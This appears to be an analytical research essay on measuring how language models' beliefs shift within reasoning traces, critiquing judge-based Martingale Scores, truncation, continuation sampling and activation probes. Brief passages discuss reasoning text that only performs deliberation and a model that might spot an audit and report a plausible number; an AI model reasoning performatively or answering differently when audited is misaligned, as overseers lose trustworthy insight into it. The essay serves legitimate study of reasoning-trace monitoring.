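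The stronger reason for using a judge is that any distortion of scale in its numbers affects the earlier and later readings alike, and so drops out of the slope. The poor calibration of self-reports is a weaker reason than it seems, because the judge is a language model too. GPT-4o had to return only the completed list, so its numbers were also quick answers, though about another model's text.

GPT-4o gave its own assessment of the question, so a positive slope is direct evidence of how the text affects a reader and only indirect evidence about the model that wrote it. A coherent judge that accounted in advance for how such traces usually develop would show no slope, however one-sided the writing. A positive slope therefore shows that the trace moved GPT-4o's assessment in a direction that its earlier number predicted.

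### Positive slopes in three domains

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. These models are now well behind the best, and only R1 had been trained specifically to reason at length. They tested each model with no system prompt, with a prompt to consider that it might be wrong, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. They also ran debates in which two copies of the model argued opposite sides.

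The questions covered three domains. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, and the opinion questions came from r/ChangeMyView. In the third domain, the model acted as a conference official deciding whether to accept a research paper after reading its abstract, the reviews and the authors' replies.

Six models, three prompts and three domains make 54 settings for step-by-step reasoning, and another 54 for debate.

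| Domain | Positive slopes, step by step | Reported average, step by step | Positive slopes, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 ± 0.011 | 6 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 18 of 18 | 0.103 ± 0.013 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper acceptance | 15 of 18 | 0.086 ± 0.012 | 18 of 18 |

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 step-by-step settings, and significantly positive in 48. The average for paper acceptance seems to ignore the signs of the slopes. Its 18 published slopes average 0.086 if the three negative ones are counted as positive, and 0.057 if they are kept negative.

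The slopes are per reasoning step, so the effect over a whole trace can be larger. When DeepSeek V3 reread 3,834 of the problems as a check, it gave about 6.5 readings per problem. If every step stretched beliefs by the same proportion, five steps with a slope of 0.103 each would give a total slope of 1.103⁵ − 1 ≈ 0.63.

The prompts give a partial check on whether the slope measures entrenchment. On forecasting questions, the published step-by-step slopes followed the expected order, averaging 0.018 with the prompt that encouraged doubt, 0.031 with no prompt and 0.062 with the prompt to argue for the existing belief. On paper acceptance, however, all three negative slopes came from the prompt designed to produce entrenchment. A model under that prompt may argue so firmly from the first sentence that the judge's first reading is already near 0 or 1, leaving later readings little room to move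 further. The slope would then be lowest for the most one-sided traces.

He and colleagues also compared the absolute value of the slope with the Brier score. Each data point was one combination of model, prompt and reasoning method, tested on more than 100 questions. Combinations with larger absolute slopes had worse scores. For step-by-step forecasting, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which a forecaster gets by always answering 0.5, and an absolute slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score worse than 0.25. They found no convincing link for paper acceptance and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers.

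They describe the link in forecasting as causal, but a comparison between settings can't establish that. Their plots of belief against outcome use the judge's final readings. If their Brier scores do too, an error by the judge could worsen both the Brier score and the slope. Suppose 60 percent of the claims in a group come true. A final reading of 0.70 on each gives an average Brier score of 0.25. If the judge overstates how confident the closing text is and reads 0.75, the score rises to 0.2625, and the slope rises as well.

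He and colleagues checked GPT-4o's readings against those of three other models and two people. The correlation was 0.78 with DeepSeek V3, 0.76 with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.75 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the two people, who each read about 20 problems, it was 0.88 and 0.72. The researchers conclude that judge bias is very unlikely to explain their results. The correlations show that GPT-4o's readings are far from arbitrary, but they would also be high if all the readers shared a bias. A judge whose numbers were all twice as far from 0.5 as another's would correlate with it perfectly. The researchers report no comparison between the judge's readings and probabilities stated by the tested models themselves.

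### Reading errors and the sign of the slope

The judges' disagreement can be used to estimate how far reading errors distort the slope. Let λ be the reliability of a reading, meaning the share of its variance that comes from real differences in belief. Let ρ be the correlation between the error in the earlier reading and the error in the later one, and let *m* be the true slope. The noise arithmetic for snap reports then becomes

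$$M = \lambda m - (1-\lambda)(1-\rho)$$

The first term is the true slope, shrunk toward zero by noise in the earlier reading. The second is regression to the mean, which is zero if the same error appears in both readings.

If two judges are equally reliable and make unrelated errors, the correlation between them equals their reliability. DeepSeek V3's correlation with GPT-4o therefore suggests a reliability (λ) of about 0.78. For an observed slope of +0.10, close to the r/ChangeMyView average, the formula gives the following true slopes.

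| Reading errors at the two steps | True slope |
|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.41 |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 0.27 |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 0.13 |

The true value is probably nearer the bottom of the table. GPT-4o filled in every field in one reply, so if it misjudged a question at the first step, it probably made the same mistake at the last step. Two judges may also make the same mistakes. Their correlation would then overstate the reliability, and the true slope would be larger than the table's value for the same ρ.

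In every row the true slope is positive and larger than the observed one. Noise of this kind can hide entrenchment, but it can't make a neutral model's slope positive. Only an error that changes with position in the trace could do that.

### The stage effect

A trace often begins by restating the question and listing considerations, and ends with a conclusion. So the early text may sound hesitant and the late text firm, even if the model's belief stays the same. We can use "stage effect" to mean any difference in how the same belief reads early and late in a trace.

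Suppose the model's belief is 0.70 throughout one trace and 0.30 throughout another. The judge reads the hesitant openings as 0.68 and 0.32 and the firm endings as 0.70 and 0.30. The changes are +0.02 and −0.02, and the earlier readings lie 0.18 above and below their average, so the slope is 0.02/0.18 = +0.11. Tone shifts each reading by only two percentage points, but this produces a slope as large as the r/ChangeMyView average, although neither belief changed.

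Reading noise means that a stage effect must be larger to explain the published slopes. With a reliability of 0.78, the judge would have to read later text as 13 percent further from the middle than earlier text if its errors persist between steps, and 41 percent further if they are independent. It would then read an unchanged belief of 0.70 as 0.73 or 0.78 one step later. The effect would also have to continue through the trace, because the published slopes are per step. A stage effect is therefore less likely to explain the whole result on opinion questions than the average of 0.037 on forecasting.

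There is some evidence that a model's written reasoning and its belief can differ in this way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how settled a model's answer was at each point in its reasoning by cutting the trace after each step, having the model finish it 50 times, and calculating the share of completions that reached the original answer. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was given 100 posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly. With a plain question, 58 percent of the responses contained at least one step that clearly shifted this share by more than 0.1. When the prompt also said that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, only 15 percent did, and the model agreed with the expert 95 percent of the time.

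The traces with the expert's opinion were still about 16 steps long, and the printed example discusses the author's intentions and responsibility at length. In that example, the share of completions reaching the original answer stayed close to 100 percent throughout. A judge reading such a trace could easily record a belief that forms gradually. Du and colleagues did not have a judge read these traces, so this is likely but unmeasured. He and colleagues themselves cite evidence that model judges favor long answers and confident ones, and the text a judge considers grows with each step and often becomes more confident.

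Debate offers a rough test of the stage effect, because two speakers arguing opposite sides are less likely to move together from hesitation to a conclusion. On forecasting questions, the slopes under debate were scattered around zero and none was significant, as we would expect if a stage effect had caused the positive slopes in step-by-step reasoning. But this could also be because debate reduces real entrenchment, as He and colleagues conclude. On paper acceptance, all 18 slopes under debate were positive, with an average of 0.143, so a single author's move from hesitant to firm writing can't explain every positive result.

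Collecting all the numbers in a single reply creates another possible error. GPT-4o was instructed to base each number only on the current and earlier steps, but its prompt contained all the steps from the start. If the ending influenced the first number, this would produce a false positive slope.

To see why, let *b* be the belief the judge would have had from the opening alone and *u* the change it would make after reading the rest. For a coherent judge, *u* averages zero at every *b*. If a fraction *k* of the change leaks into the early reading, that reading becomes *b* + *ku* and the measured change becomes (1 − *k*)*u*. With *V* as the variance of *b* and *U* as the variance of *u*, the slope is

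$$M = \frac{k(1-k)\,U}{V + k^2 U}$$

Suppose beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions (*V* = 0.04), changes have a standard deviation of about 0.14 (*U* = 0.02), and a fifth of the change leaks (*k* = 0.2). The slope is then 0.0032/0.0408 = +0.08. Nobody has reported how much leaks in practice. A researcher could prevent the leak by using separate calls, each showing the judge one more step, but this would take more calls and make the readings less consistent.

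Testing for a stage effect takes more work, because the researcher needs passages from different points in a trace where the tested model's belief is known to be the same. Akke and colleagues' proposed noise correction would not help, because a stage effect shifts readings in a consistent way.

### Readings before and after new data

Akke and colleagues used a judge in a different setting and found the opposite sign. They tested whether language models can choose laboratory experiments well, using published datasets of measured results. In one dataset, a candidate experiment combines a ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), a base, a solvent, a temperature and a concentration. In each of a campaign's ten rounds, the model reasoned about the results so far and proposed a batch of combinations. A program looked up the results and added them to the next prompt.

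After each round, GPT-5 mini read the tested model's complete trace and its chosen batch. For each component, such as the ligand, it assigned the possible values probabilities that summed to 1, based on how likely the tested model thought each value was to be the best. It was told to report the tested model's belief, "not your own opinion, and not the ground truth".

The belief analysis covered six datasets and five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Prompts gave full chemical names, used generic labels such as "ligand 1", or disguised the task as a choice among plants, vehicles and animals. The judge read 13,484 traces from 1,350 campaigns. The Martingale Score, corrected for noise, was negative at every step under all three types of prompt, and excess movement was positive. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after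 later ones. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data and that their results rule out entrenchment in this setting.

| | He and colleagues | Akke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Between the readings | The model writes more of the same trace | Results arrive and the model writes a new trace |
| Text behind each reading | The trace up to one step | A complete trace and the chosen batch |
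| Belief the judge gives | Its own | The tested model's, as the judge infers it |
| Form of the question | Yes or no | Which of several values is best |
| Correction for reading noise | None | Uses the reading from one round earlier |
| Slope | Mostly positive | Negative |

These results are compatible because one study measures how a reader's belief changes while a model thinks without new information, and the other measures how a model responds to data. A model might become more confident in a view within one trace, then abandon it too quickly when the next result comes in. Akke and colleagues present their work as a complement to the earlier finding. Their design is also less exposed to a stage effect, because every reading covers a complete trace that ends in a decision. But the studies also differ in the use of new data and the form of the question, so the negative slope doesn't show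 that a stage effect caused the positive slopes in the other study.

A judge can also mistake exploration for belief. A model may propose a ligand because it is promising or because nobody has tried it yet, and 92 percent of the traces mentioned exploration. If the judge treats "let's test this one next" as a sign that the model thinks the ligand is the best, the ligand's probability will rise in one round and fall in the next as the model moves on. That would look like over-reaction even if the model's opinion never changed. The noise correction removes this error only if the error is independent from round to round. This problem is probably limited because the models stayed close to combinations they had already tried.

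Akke and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5 mini, more thoroughly than most. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-8B reread GPT-5.4's traces on one chemical dataset, and both models' readings correlated with GPT-5 mini's at above 0.8. This comparison left out probabilities below 0.02, and again measures only whether judges agree.

Akke and colleagues also compared the judge-read beliefs with the measured results, counting a value as good if its average result was in the top third for its component. The beliefs separated good values from the rest only modestly, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Expected calibration error was almost 0.3, and they say they can't tell whether the models overstate their beliefs or the judge misreads them. The scoring may be partly responsible, because the judge gave the probability that a value was the single best one, whereas the scoring was based on whether it was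 in the top third. With twelve ligands, a model with no information about which is best should give each a probability of 1/12, although four count as good. Even perfect readings of a well-calibrated model would therefore look badly calibrated.

The other check compares the readings with beliefs inferred from the model's choices. The inferred probability of each value of a component is a weighted average of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of possible values, and the share of the batch that uses that value. For a batch of *B* experiments, the weights are *n*/(*n* + *B*) and *B*/(*n* + *B*). Suppose there are twelve ligands and three of the five proposed experiments use the same one. Its inferred probability is (12/17)(1/12) + (5/17)(3/5) = 4/17, or about 0.24. Including 1/*n* keeps the estimate from jumping to 0 or 1 on the basis of a few choices.

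The judge-read and inferred beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 and a rank correlation of 0.55, and both indicated over-reaction. This is better evidence than agreement between two judges, because the inferred beliefs come from what the model did. The two measures aren't independent, though, since the judge could see the chosen batch. Akke and colleagues argue that the judge did not simply copy the choices. In 35 percent of batches, a value the judge rated most probable was not in the batch. The judge also gave chosen values an average probability of 0.32 when the model had stated a reason for them and 0.14 when it had not, so it was using the reasoning. But if the model tests a ligand out of curiosity, both measures will still count this as belief.

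### Judges compared with the models they read

A more direct test is to compare a judge's reading with the tested model's own report on the same question. Podolak and Verma did this for the confidence of DeepSeek R1-32B on 270 factual and mathematical questions. Their judge, GPT-4o mini, first listed the candidate answers mentioned in the trace, then chose the one that DeepSeek would most likely give, replying with a single letter. Its token probabilities for the letters showed how uncertain it was. If nearly all the probability was on one letter, the judge had read the trace as confident.

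After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, DeepSeek's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.851. The uncertainty of a second model that read the reasoning did almost as well, at 0.841. When DeepSeek answered without reasoning, its stated confidence was barely better than chance, at 0.56. Podolak and Verma conclude that almost all of DeepSeek's confidence signal is in the written reasoning, and that it has no separate hidden confidence to report.

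This result is less general than it sounds, for two reasons. First, DeepSeek was instructed to keep reevaluating its confidence in its reasoning, and in the example trace it writes that its confidence is high. Few traces are so explicit. Second, the model reading the trace may also have drawn on its own knowledge. It was told not to give its own answer, but if it recognizes an answer as wrong, it may still be less certain that DeepSeek will give it, which would improve its score without any help from the trace.

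The judge and DeepSeek were about equally good at spotting errors, as measured by AUROC, but they often ranked individual questions differently (rank correlation 0.57). This matters little for flagging doubtful answers, but a consistency test relies on the change in belief on each question, and that change could differ considerably depending on whether the judge or DeepSeek supplied the beliefs.

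*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) directly compared self-reported changes in belief with a judge's estimates, although the judge read messages instead of reasoning traces. In the benchmark, AI assistants arrange meetings without seeing each other's calendars. After each round, every assistant reported how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, giving each time slot a whole number from −3 to +3. Positive numbers meant the slot now seemed more likely to be occupied. Gemini 3.1 Pro later read the messages each assistant had received and estimated the change on the same scale.

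| Slots in 90 games | Number |
|---|---|
| Both the judge and the assistant reported a change | 4,472 |
| Only the judge reported a change | 2,356 |
| Only the assistant reported a change | 3,442 |

When both showed a change, they agreed on its direction 64.3 percent of the time. Chance agreement would be about 50 percent if increases and decreases were equally common. The correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.43 on these slots, and 0.29 after including slots where only one showed a change.

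It isn't clear whether the judge's estimates or the self-reports were closer to the assistants' real beliefs. Belief changes went toward the true state of the calendar 59 percent of the time according to the judge and 53 percent of the time according to the assistants. The judge estimated how the messages *should* have changed the recipient's beliefs, but an assistant may ignore or misunderstand a message. Zou and colleagues treat the two as complementary measures that can't replace each other. A consistency test could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model depending on which measure it uses.

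The problem may be harder within a single trace, where changes from one step to the next are often small. Du and colleagues used the completions described earlier to look for consequential steps in solutions to 180 mathematics problems. They counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In Qwen3-1.7B's solutions without its reasoning mode, only about 2 percent of steps qualified, and they were hard to identify from their wording. In one trace, the model twice raised the possibility that it had made a mistake. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. The second time, it found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

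Du and colleagues then asked four judges, with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, to find the consequential steps in two ways. In the first, the judge estimated the chance of reaching the final answer after seeing each step, and the researchers took the difference between neighboring estimates. This is close to the procedure He and colleagues used. In the second, the judge directly rated how much each step had changed that chance. Judges score higher when they rank consequential steps above the rest. Random guessing scores about 0.02, and the best expected score is about 0.6 because the completions are themselves a random sample.

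| How the researchers found the important steps | Score |
|---|---|
| Differences between the judge's step-by-step estimates | 0.018 to 0.027 |
| Direct ratings from the best judge | 0.065 |
| A trained model, on solutions with a wrong answer | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| A trained model, on solutions with a right answer | 0.065 to 0.10 |

Differences between step-by-step estimates did no better than guessing, and using larger judges did not help. The trained models scored better after learning from thousands of steps whose effects Du and colleagues had already measured, so the text does contain some information about which steps matter, though much less when the answer is right. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to recognize than the step that solves a problem.

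These judges were smaller than GPT-4o, and they estimated what answer a model would reach, not whether a forecast would come true. A judge could also read the overall level of a belief well and still miss when it changes. The published Martingale Scores are slopes per step, calculated from changes between readings. If a judge can't tell when a model's answer became more likely, changes in its readings may mostly reflect how the writing sounds.

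## Reading belief inside one trace without a judge

A judge adds its own interpretation to every number it reads from a trace. Researchers can avoid this by taking both the earlier and the later belief from the tested model itself. They can ask for two reports in one response, cut the trace partway and ask for an answer, have the model finish the trace many times from each point, or train a probe on the model's activations.

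| Method | What each reading depends on | Cost | Does it remove the mode gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports in one response | First report: the question. Second report: the question, the first report, the trace and the answer | A few extra tokens, plus training if the reports are to be accurate | No |
| Cutting the trace | The question, the trace up to the cut and the demand for an answer | One short completion per cut | No, but the gap shrinks later in the trace |
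| Continuing from each point | The question, the trace up to that point and the sampled continuations | Hundreds of completions per trace | Yes, but the martingale test can then no longer fail |
| Probes | The activations so far and the labels used in training | Many labeled traces, then almost nothing per reading | Mostly, depending on the labels |

### Two reports in one response

Finlay and colleagues train a model to write its numerical confidence that it will solve a problem, then its trace and answer, then its numerical confidence that the answer is right.

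During training, the model makes 32 attempts at each problem. Attempt *i* earns the reward

$$R_i = c_i + f_i + \big[1 - (p_{\text{pre},i} - \hat{p})^2\big] + \big[1 - (p_{\text{post},i} - c_i)^2\big]$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *f<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the response has the required format, and p̂ is the share of the 32 attempts that were right. Suppose 24 attempts were right, so p̂ is 0.75. A first confidence of 0.60 scores 1 − 0.15² = 0.9775, whether or not that attempt was right. A second confidence of 0.95 scores 0.9975 if the answer is right and 0.0975 if it is wrong.

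The first confidence is hard to train alongside everything else. The training method compares 32 attempts at the same problem, which all share the target p̂. If their first confidences are similar, the rewards for them are nearly equal and the model learns little from them, while the rewards that depend on right and wrong answers vary much more. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together, the first confidence collapsed to a few values and never recovered. They solved this with a warm-up that trained only the first confidence, for 400 of the 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter one.

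After this training, the 7B model's expected calibration error on held-out mathematics problems was 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that used a single confidence. That error measures only the second confidence, so it doesn't show whether the first was accurate. Finlay and colleagues also used the held-out problems to choose which version of each model to report, which probably makes all the methods look a little better than they are.

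To test whether the choice of targets matters, the researchers swapped the two targets, training the first confidence on the single attempt's result and the second on the success rate. On mathematics, the swap slightly lowered the 7B model's error, from 0.028 to 0.024, but greatly raised the 30B model's, from 0.022 to 0.087. On three other question sets, both models had lower error with the original targets. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the 7B model's error was 0.296 with the original targets and 0.529 with the swapped ones.

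Swapping the targets probably harms the second confidence more. Under a squared penalty, the best first confidence is the chance of success given only the question, whether the target is one attempt or the average of 32, so using one attempt just adds noise. But training the second confidence on the success rate does not train the model to lower it when a particular answer looks wrong.

Finlay and colleagues report that on the three other question sets, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 4.97 points when its answer was right and fell by 3.61 points when it was wrong. The changes varied by set, and on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, confidence fell by 6.2 points even when the answer was right. The 30B model's confidence fell after right answers on all four sets, by between 7 and 34 points.

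Because both numbers concern the same attempt, their averages over many questions should be equal. We can check this by combining the published averages for right and wrong answers, weighted by how often the model was right.

| Question set | Model | Average before reasoning | Average after reasoning | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (training domain) | 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
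| GPQA | 7B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 7B | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics (training domain) | 30B | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| GPQA | 30B | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The 7B model nearly satisfies the rule on mathematics and breaks it by up to 12 points elsewhere. The 30B model's first confidence is about 0.9 on every set, although its success rate ranges from 5 to 82 percent. Its confidence after reasoning is 10 to 43 points lower, mostly because the first number is badly inflated. Training both reports does not remove the gap between them, which remains large for the 30B model.

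A developer could apply the same scheme to a fixed claim by training the model's quick report on the tram question toward the average of its later reasoned reports. If this worked, the quick report would move from 0.35 toward 0.59, but a martingale test on the same pair of reports would then mainly check whether the training had succeeded.

### Cutting the trace and asking

Researchers first cut traces short to test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues truncated traces or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed, and found that models relied heavily on the trace for some tasks and ignored it for others.

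Researchers now use the same cut to follow an answer as it develops. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Before the first reasoning step and after each one, the researcher inserts the marker that ends the model's reasoning, adds the opening words of an answer and lets the model complete it. A trace with *n* steps gives *n* + 1 answers.

Interrupting a trace can also elicit probabilities. In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) studied models solving logical problems to find out which parts of a trace influence the answer and which are "fake reasoning manufactured to sound plausible". According to *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a later project on the same problem, they cut the trace partway and asked the model for its confidence in the final answer. The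 later project notes that a model asked directly could recognize the interruption as an audit and give a plausible number whatever its internal state.

Cutting a trace at many points takes little extra compute. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), each forced answer is at most 64 tokens long, so 30 cuts add fewer than 2,000 tokens. The cuts also suggest that much of a typical trace could be removed. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), dropping the last segments of the traces removed 67.4 percent of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by only 8.6 percent.

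For a consistency test, though, we need to know whether interrupting the trace creates another snap report. Interrupting at the start does, because the model is forced to answer without any prior reasoning. Interrupting at the end gives a reasoned report, because the trace is complete. Interrupting anywhere in between gives a quick answer based on part of the trace.

Suppose we cut the Port Ansel traces after the first sentence, which is one of the two equally likely openings from the earlier example. The forced reports are invented.

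| Opening sentence | Forced report after it | Average final report | Change still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished track | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Delays | 0.25 | 0.28 | +0.03 |
| Average of the two | 0.425 | 0.59 | +0.165 |

The mode gap of 0.24 is now split into a rise of 0.075 up to the cut and 0.165 after it. When the forced report is 0.35 higher, the later change is 0.27 higher, which gives a slope, or Martingale Score, of 0.27/0.35 = +0.77. A researcher would read this as strong entrenchment, but the model may only have been unable to work out in a quick answer what the opening sentence implied. Cutting the trace therefore turns the mode gap into a stage effect that fades as the trace goes on.

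In *Measuring Beliefs of Language Models During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sosis found evidence that forced answers lag behind in this way. The experiments tested five Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic questions with three options. After every sentence of a trace, Sosis added "The answer is" to see which option the model chose, and separately sampled ten continuations of the trace and counted their final answers.

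The continuations and the forced answers disagreed sharply. When the original trace had reached the right answer, continuations from almost any point also reached it, except in the smallest model. Forced answers were barely more accurate 60 to 80 percent of the way through the trace than at the beginning, and became accurate only when the trace was about to state the result. A researcher using forced answers would therefore have recorded a sudden change of belief near the end, even though the model was very likely to get the question right throughout.

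This may be an extreme case. These are old, small models with no training for reasoning, and the questions need several steps of arithmetic. Every model got fewer than half of them right without reasoning, and all but the smallest got more than three quarters right with it. On CommonsenseQA, where reasoning hardly helped, the forced answers matched the eventual answer more often from early on. The forced reading probably lags most on questions that require calculation.

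Sosis also found that the smaller models preferred certain answer letters, and that the preferred letter sometimes depended on how many sentences came before the cut. If a model leans toward "C" after two sentences and "B" after five, its forced answers will look like a change of belief, even though the shift comes from the format rather than the reasoning.

Another test shows that a forced answer can differ from the one a model would reach by reasoning further. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gave stronger models partial traces written by weaker ones. The stronger models often recovered from a mistake in the trace when they could continue reasoning, but they often repeated the weaker model's wrong answer when they had to answer immediately. Both conditions used the same partial traces, so the difference came from whether the model could reason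 further.

A researcher could reduce the lag by letting the model write a fixed amount of further reasoning after each cut, but she can remove it only by letting the model finish.

### Continuing from each point

Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues sample one reasoning trace and, every 16 tokens, let the model finish its reasoning 16 times from that point instead of forcing an answer. They then count the answers it reaches. If 12 of the 16 continuations end at the answer 18, the reading for 18 at that point is 0.75. They call the sequence of readings an answer-distribution trajectory. In one of their examples, the most common answer is 12 early in the trace and 18 later.

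For a forecast, the researcher would average the probabilities stated in the continuations. The Port Ansel reading would then start at 0.59, because continuations from an empty trace are ordinary reasoned reports. This method doesn't use the snap report of 0.35, so the mode gap disappears.

The same design prevents the test from finding any bias because, as the earlier example with two openings showed, such readings satisfy the martingale property for any model. In symbols, let *p<sub>k</sub>*(*a*) be the exact probability that the model ends at answer *a*, given the first *k* tokens of its trace, and let *t* be a possible next token. Then

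$$E\big[p_{k+1}(a)\big] = \sum_{t} P(t \mid \text{first } k \text{ tokens}) \; P(a \mid \text{first } k \text{ tokens},\, t) = p_k(a)$$

This is a case of the tower law, which says that the probability of an event given less information equals the average of its probabilities given more information. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) uses this law to prove the general result that successive probabilities of one outcome form a martingale if each is correct given the information so far and no information is lost along the way.

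Suppose a model picks "yes" or "no" at random in its first sentence and spends the next 2,000 words defending its choice. Its probability of ending at "yes" starts at 0.5, goes to 1 or 0 after the first sentence and stays there. The average change is zero at every point, so the Martingale Score is zero even though the model is completely entrenched. The flat stretch after the first sentence shows that the rest of the trace had no effect on the outcome, but a model that solved the problem in its first sentence and then explained the solution would produce the same flat stretch.

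The property holds here because every reading concerns the same final answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model gives a series of answers, and each reading is the distribution of the *next* one. Those distributions don't have to be consistent with each other mathematically, so the model can fail their test. When the property holds, the readings converge to a limit, which they treat as the model's final belief.

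If this method does show a slope, we should first suspect measurement error. The most obvious source is the limited number of continuations, which pushes the slope below zero just as averaging a few reasoned reports does. With beliefs averaging 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, 16 continuations per point would give a slope of −0.25 for a model that obeys the rule exactly, and getting within 0.03 of zero would take about 170. A solution that needs fewer continuations is to draw two separate batches at the earlier point, use one as the earlier belief, and measure the change from the other. The errors in the two batches are independent, so they no longer create a slope.

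The noise also affects measures of how much a belief moves. A belief that stays at exactly 0.5 would seem to move by about 0.14 on average between neighboring points if each reading came from 16 continuations. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues add up such movements along the trace, so some of the movement they record is probably noise.

Length limits cause a second problem. If a model may write 600 more tokens from every point in a trace, its total budget grows along the trace, and it may solve more problems at later points for that reason alone. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) controls for this by comparing continuations from a partial trace with fresh attempts that have the same total number of tokens. With that control, most apparent shifts within a trace turned out to be effects of the budget. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues use a 600-token limit and the same settings for traces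 and continuations. If the limit restarts at each point, their readings have this problem too.

A third error comes from tracking only the probability of the answer that the trace eventually reached. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.6 on "yes" and 0.4 on "no", and its traces end at those answers 60 and 40 percent of the time. The average probability of its eventual answer is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 at the start and 1 at the end. This average rises for any model that isn't certain from the start, including one that follows the rules of probability perfectly. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing which answer to track before they see how the trace ends.

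Continuing from every point also takes a lot of compute. A trace of 600 tokens has 39 points, including the start and the end, so it needs 624 continuations. If each completed trace is also about 600 tokens long, the model writes about 185,000 tokens to measure one trace. The number of tokens grows with the square of the trace's length, so a trace of 10,000 tokens would take about 50 million.

One trace is also weak evidence about the model. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tested 16 open models on four sets of mathematics and science questions, and recorded the point after which one answer kept at least 80 percent of the probability. This point had a standard deviation of 32 percent of the trace's length among traces from the same model on the same question set, but only 16 percent across the models' averages. Sampling noise accounts for some of the variation within a model, but a researcher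 would still need many traces before concluding that one model settles on an answer earlier than another.

### Reading the activations

A probe can read the model after every token without interrupting it, because it uses activations the model already computes. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with forced answers and with a second model reading the text, all on the same traces. Most of the traces came from DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, drawn from MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has hard graduate-level science questions.

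The probes were trained on traces cut off at random points to predict the option the model would eventually choose. A second prediction came from the token probabilities of the four answer letters when the model was forced to answer. The third came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial trace and either named the option the model had settled on or replied that the text was not enough to tell.

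On the recall questions, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning of the trace, while the text monitor needed to read much more of it. On one question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of more than 90 percent at the first step. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. On the hard science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

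Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how quickly the accuracy of two methods rose along the trace. A value of zero means that both improved at the same rate.

| Model and comparison | Recall questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, probe and text monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek R1, forced answer and text monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, probe and text monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
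| gpt-oss-120b, forced answer and text monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is large for R1 and smaller for gpt-oss-120b, whose belief was still ahead of its text on hard questions. The monitor's instructions explain some of the gap, since a monitor allowed to say that the text isn't enough will often do so early on. Even so, this is good evidence for a stage effect in judge-read beliefs. On an easy question, a judge can see a conclusion form gradually even though the model was nearly certain from the first step. The effect probably depends on how hard the question is for the model. Among R1 and its smaller versions, a probe at the start of the trace predicted the final answer more accurately for larger models.

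Expressions of doubt in the text may show that a model was unsure at some point without showing when its belief changed. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on recall questions, the probe's reading stayed at 90 percent or higher throughout. These traces had 0.020 reconsiderations, realizations or changes of approach per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. But when Boppana and colleagues looked for such moments within ten steps of a jump in the probe's reading, they found no consistent pattern across models and question sets.

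The probes and forced answers disagreed in the smaller versions of R1, where the probes' accuracy rose along the trace while the forced answers' accuracy stayed about the same. Boppana and colleagues suggest that this is because a forced answer puts the model in a situation it would not have reached by itself. Sosis found the same lag in small models. R1 itself could give its eventual answer early when forced, so the lag seems to matter less in large models on easy questions.

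### What a probe's training labels make it measure

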